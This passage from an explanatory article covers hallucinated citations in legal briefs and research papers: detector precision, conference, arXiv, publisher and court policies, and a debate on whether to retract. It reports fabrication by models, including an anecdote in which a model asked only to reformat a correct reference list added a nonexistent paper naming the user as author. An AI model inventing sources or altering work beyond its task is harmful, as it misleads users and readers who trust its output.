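| Precision | 47.6% | 2.7% |
| F1 | 60.5% | 5.3% |

A law clerk would have to check 302 flagged citations to find eight errors, while checking 302 at random would find about three. The system is more useful if the clerk already suspects that a chatbot wrote the document. GPT-5.1 invented 6.6% of its citations when the same researchers had it write legal documents, and at that rate about 16% of the citations the system flags would be fabricated.

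The same arithmetic applies to academic tools. If 1% of references were fake, fewer than 2% of the references GPT-5.2 flagged would be fake, based on the rates *CiteAudit* reports. For the *CiteAudit* researchers' own system, the figure would be about 16%.

Long briefs would be harder still. GPT-5 ran out of steps on 37% of the excerpts, even though a typical excerpt has only two citations. The longest brief in the collection has more than 1,000. But some of the apparent false alarms turned out to be real mistakes by the lawyers, such as "216 F.3d 659" instead of "276 F.3d 659", which had gone unnoticed for years.

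### What institutions now require

The programme chairs of the ACL 2026 conference rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted. Software had flagged possible fake citations in the final versions, and senior members of the committee confirmed that the cited works didn't exist. The conference later decided that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

ACL's reviewers had already found many nonexistent references during review, and the conference had also rejected the papers that contained them. The chairs don't say how many, so nobody can work out what share the reviewers missed. Authors may also have added some of the fakes after review.

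ICLR 2026 checked submissions for fabricated references before acceptance. Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for people to check, in around 1,000 manuscripts. Li and colleagues count 647 submissions that the chairs rejected for fabricated references. If the two counts cover the same screening, about a third of the flagged manuscripts passed the human check, and an automatic penalty would have punished their authors for the software's mistakes.

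arXiv has also decided to act. Badalova and Mayr cite a 2026 report in *Nature* that researchers who use hallucinated references will face a ban from the server.

Naddaf and Quill report that Springer Nature withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, does not let authors resubmit papers that contain them. In January 2026 she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions because of fake references. She finds them with plagiarism software, which is normally used to detect copied text. A real reference should match entries in other papers' reference lists, so she looks up the ones that match only partly or oddly. She didn't do this before 2025, which supports the explanation that fakes got through because nobody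 checked for them.

Some judges require lawyers to disclose their use of AI, according to Liu and colleagues. Disclosure helps judges decide which filings to check but doesn't verify anything. Florida's rule requires filers to verify their own citations. A federal court in Ohio warned a lawyer that it would disregard case citations without pincites. Pincites at least save the reader from searching a whole opinion for one passage.

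There is little good evidence that any of these rules reduce the number of fakes. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a reference checker, told Naddaf and Quill that the checker flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in published papers. He thinks publishers catch a large share of the fakes. But publishers may be rejecting weak papers for other reasons, as arXiv's moderators probably do. In law, Liu and colleagues found that filings with fabricated citations kept increasing despite heavier sanctions. But the use of AI also increased, and there might have been even more of these filings without the sanctions.

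### The dispute over retraction

The former medical editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly as a deterrent. Deterrence works only if authors expect to be caught. Publishers had taken no action on nearly all the papers in the Lancet audit, so careless authors currently have little to fear.

David Resnik thinks the penalty for an invented reference should depend on the reference's role. He and Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, argue that the references in a literature review are its data. If the review's findings rest on an invented reference, they would call it data fabrication, a form of research misconduct. Hosseini would require a public correction even if the invented reference were only mentioned in passing in an introduction. Renee Hoch of the publisher PLOS told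 Retraction Watch that misconduct also involves intent, which universities, not journals, have to judge.

The NeurIPS board took the mildest position, that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Jessica, in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, replies that references are evidence, and that conferences should treat invented ones like invented experimental results. She accepts that such mistakes can be accidental. Just before a deadline, a friend of hers gave a model a complete and correct reference list and asked it to fix the formatting. The model added a nonexistent paper that listed the friend as an author. But Jessica thinks researchers who know models can do this and still don't check the result aren't prioritizing accuracy. She cares less about whether NeurIPS retracts the 2025 papers than about whether it shows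 that it won't tolerate invented references in future.

Resnik and the board ask whether the paper's conclusions still stand. Jessica asks whether readers can trust its authors, and a fake reference can damage that trust even if every conclusion is correct. How much trust the authors should lose depends partly on how the fake got into the paper. Someone who asked for "two references that support this claim" never read the source, while Jessica's friend had a correct list but didn't reread it.

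A rule requiring retraction for any fake citation is also hard to apply consistently. A commenter on Retraction Watch asks whether journals should also retract papers that cite real sources for claims those sources don't support, and another says yes. About 8% of citations in medical papers have a serious error of that kind. If the errors were spread independently, 98% of papers with 50 references would contain at least one. A misrepresented source can also mislead readers more than a fake one in the background section. But a rule about fakes is easier to enforce, because whether a work exists is less open to argument than what it means.

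Spinellis would rather require fewer references. He quotes a colleague who called hallucinated references "very much typos" that don't change a paper's conclusions, and takes this as a sign that many references are unnecessary. Einstein's paper on special relativity had none. Shorter lists would give less credit to earlier researchers and make related work harder to find. But a reviewer who would never open 50 sources might open ten, and could then check whether they exist and support the claims.
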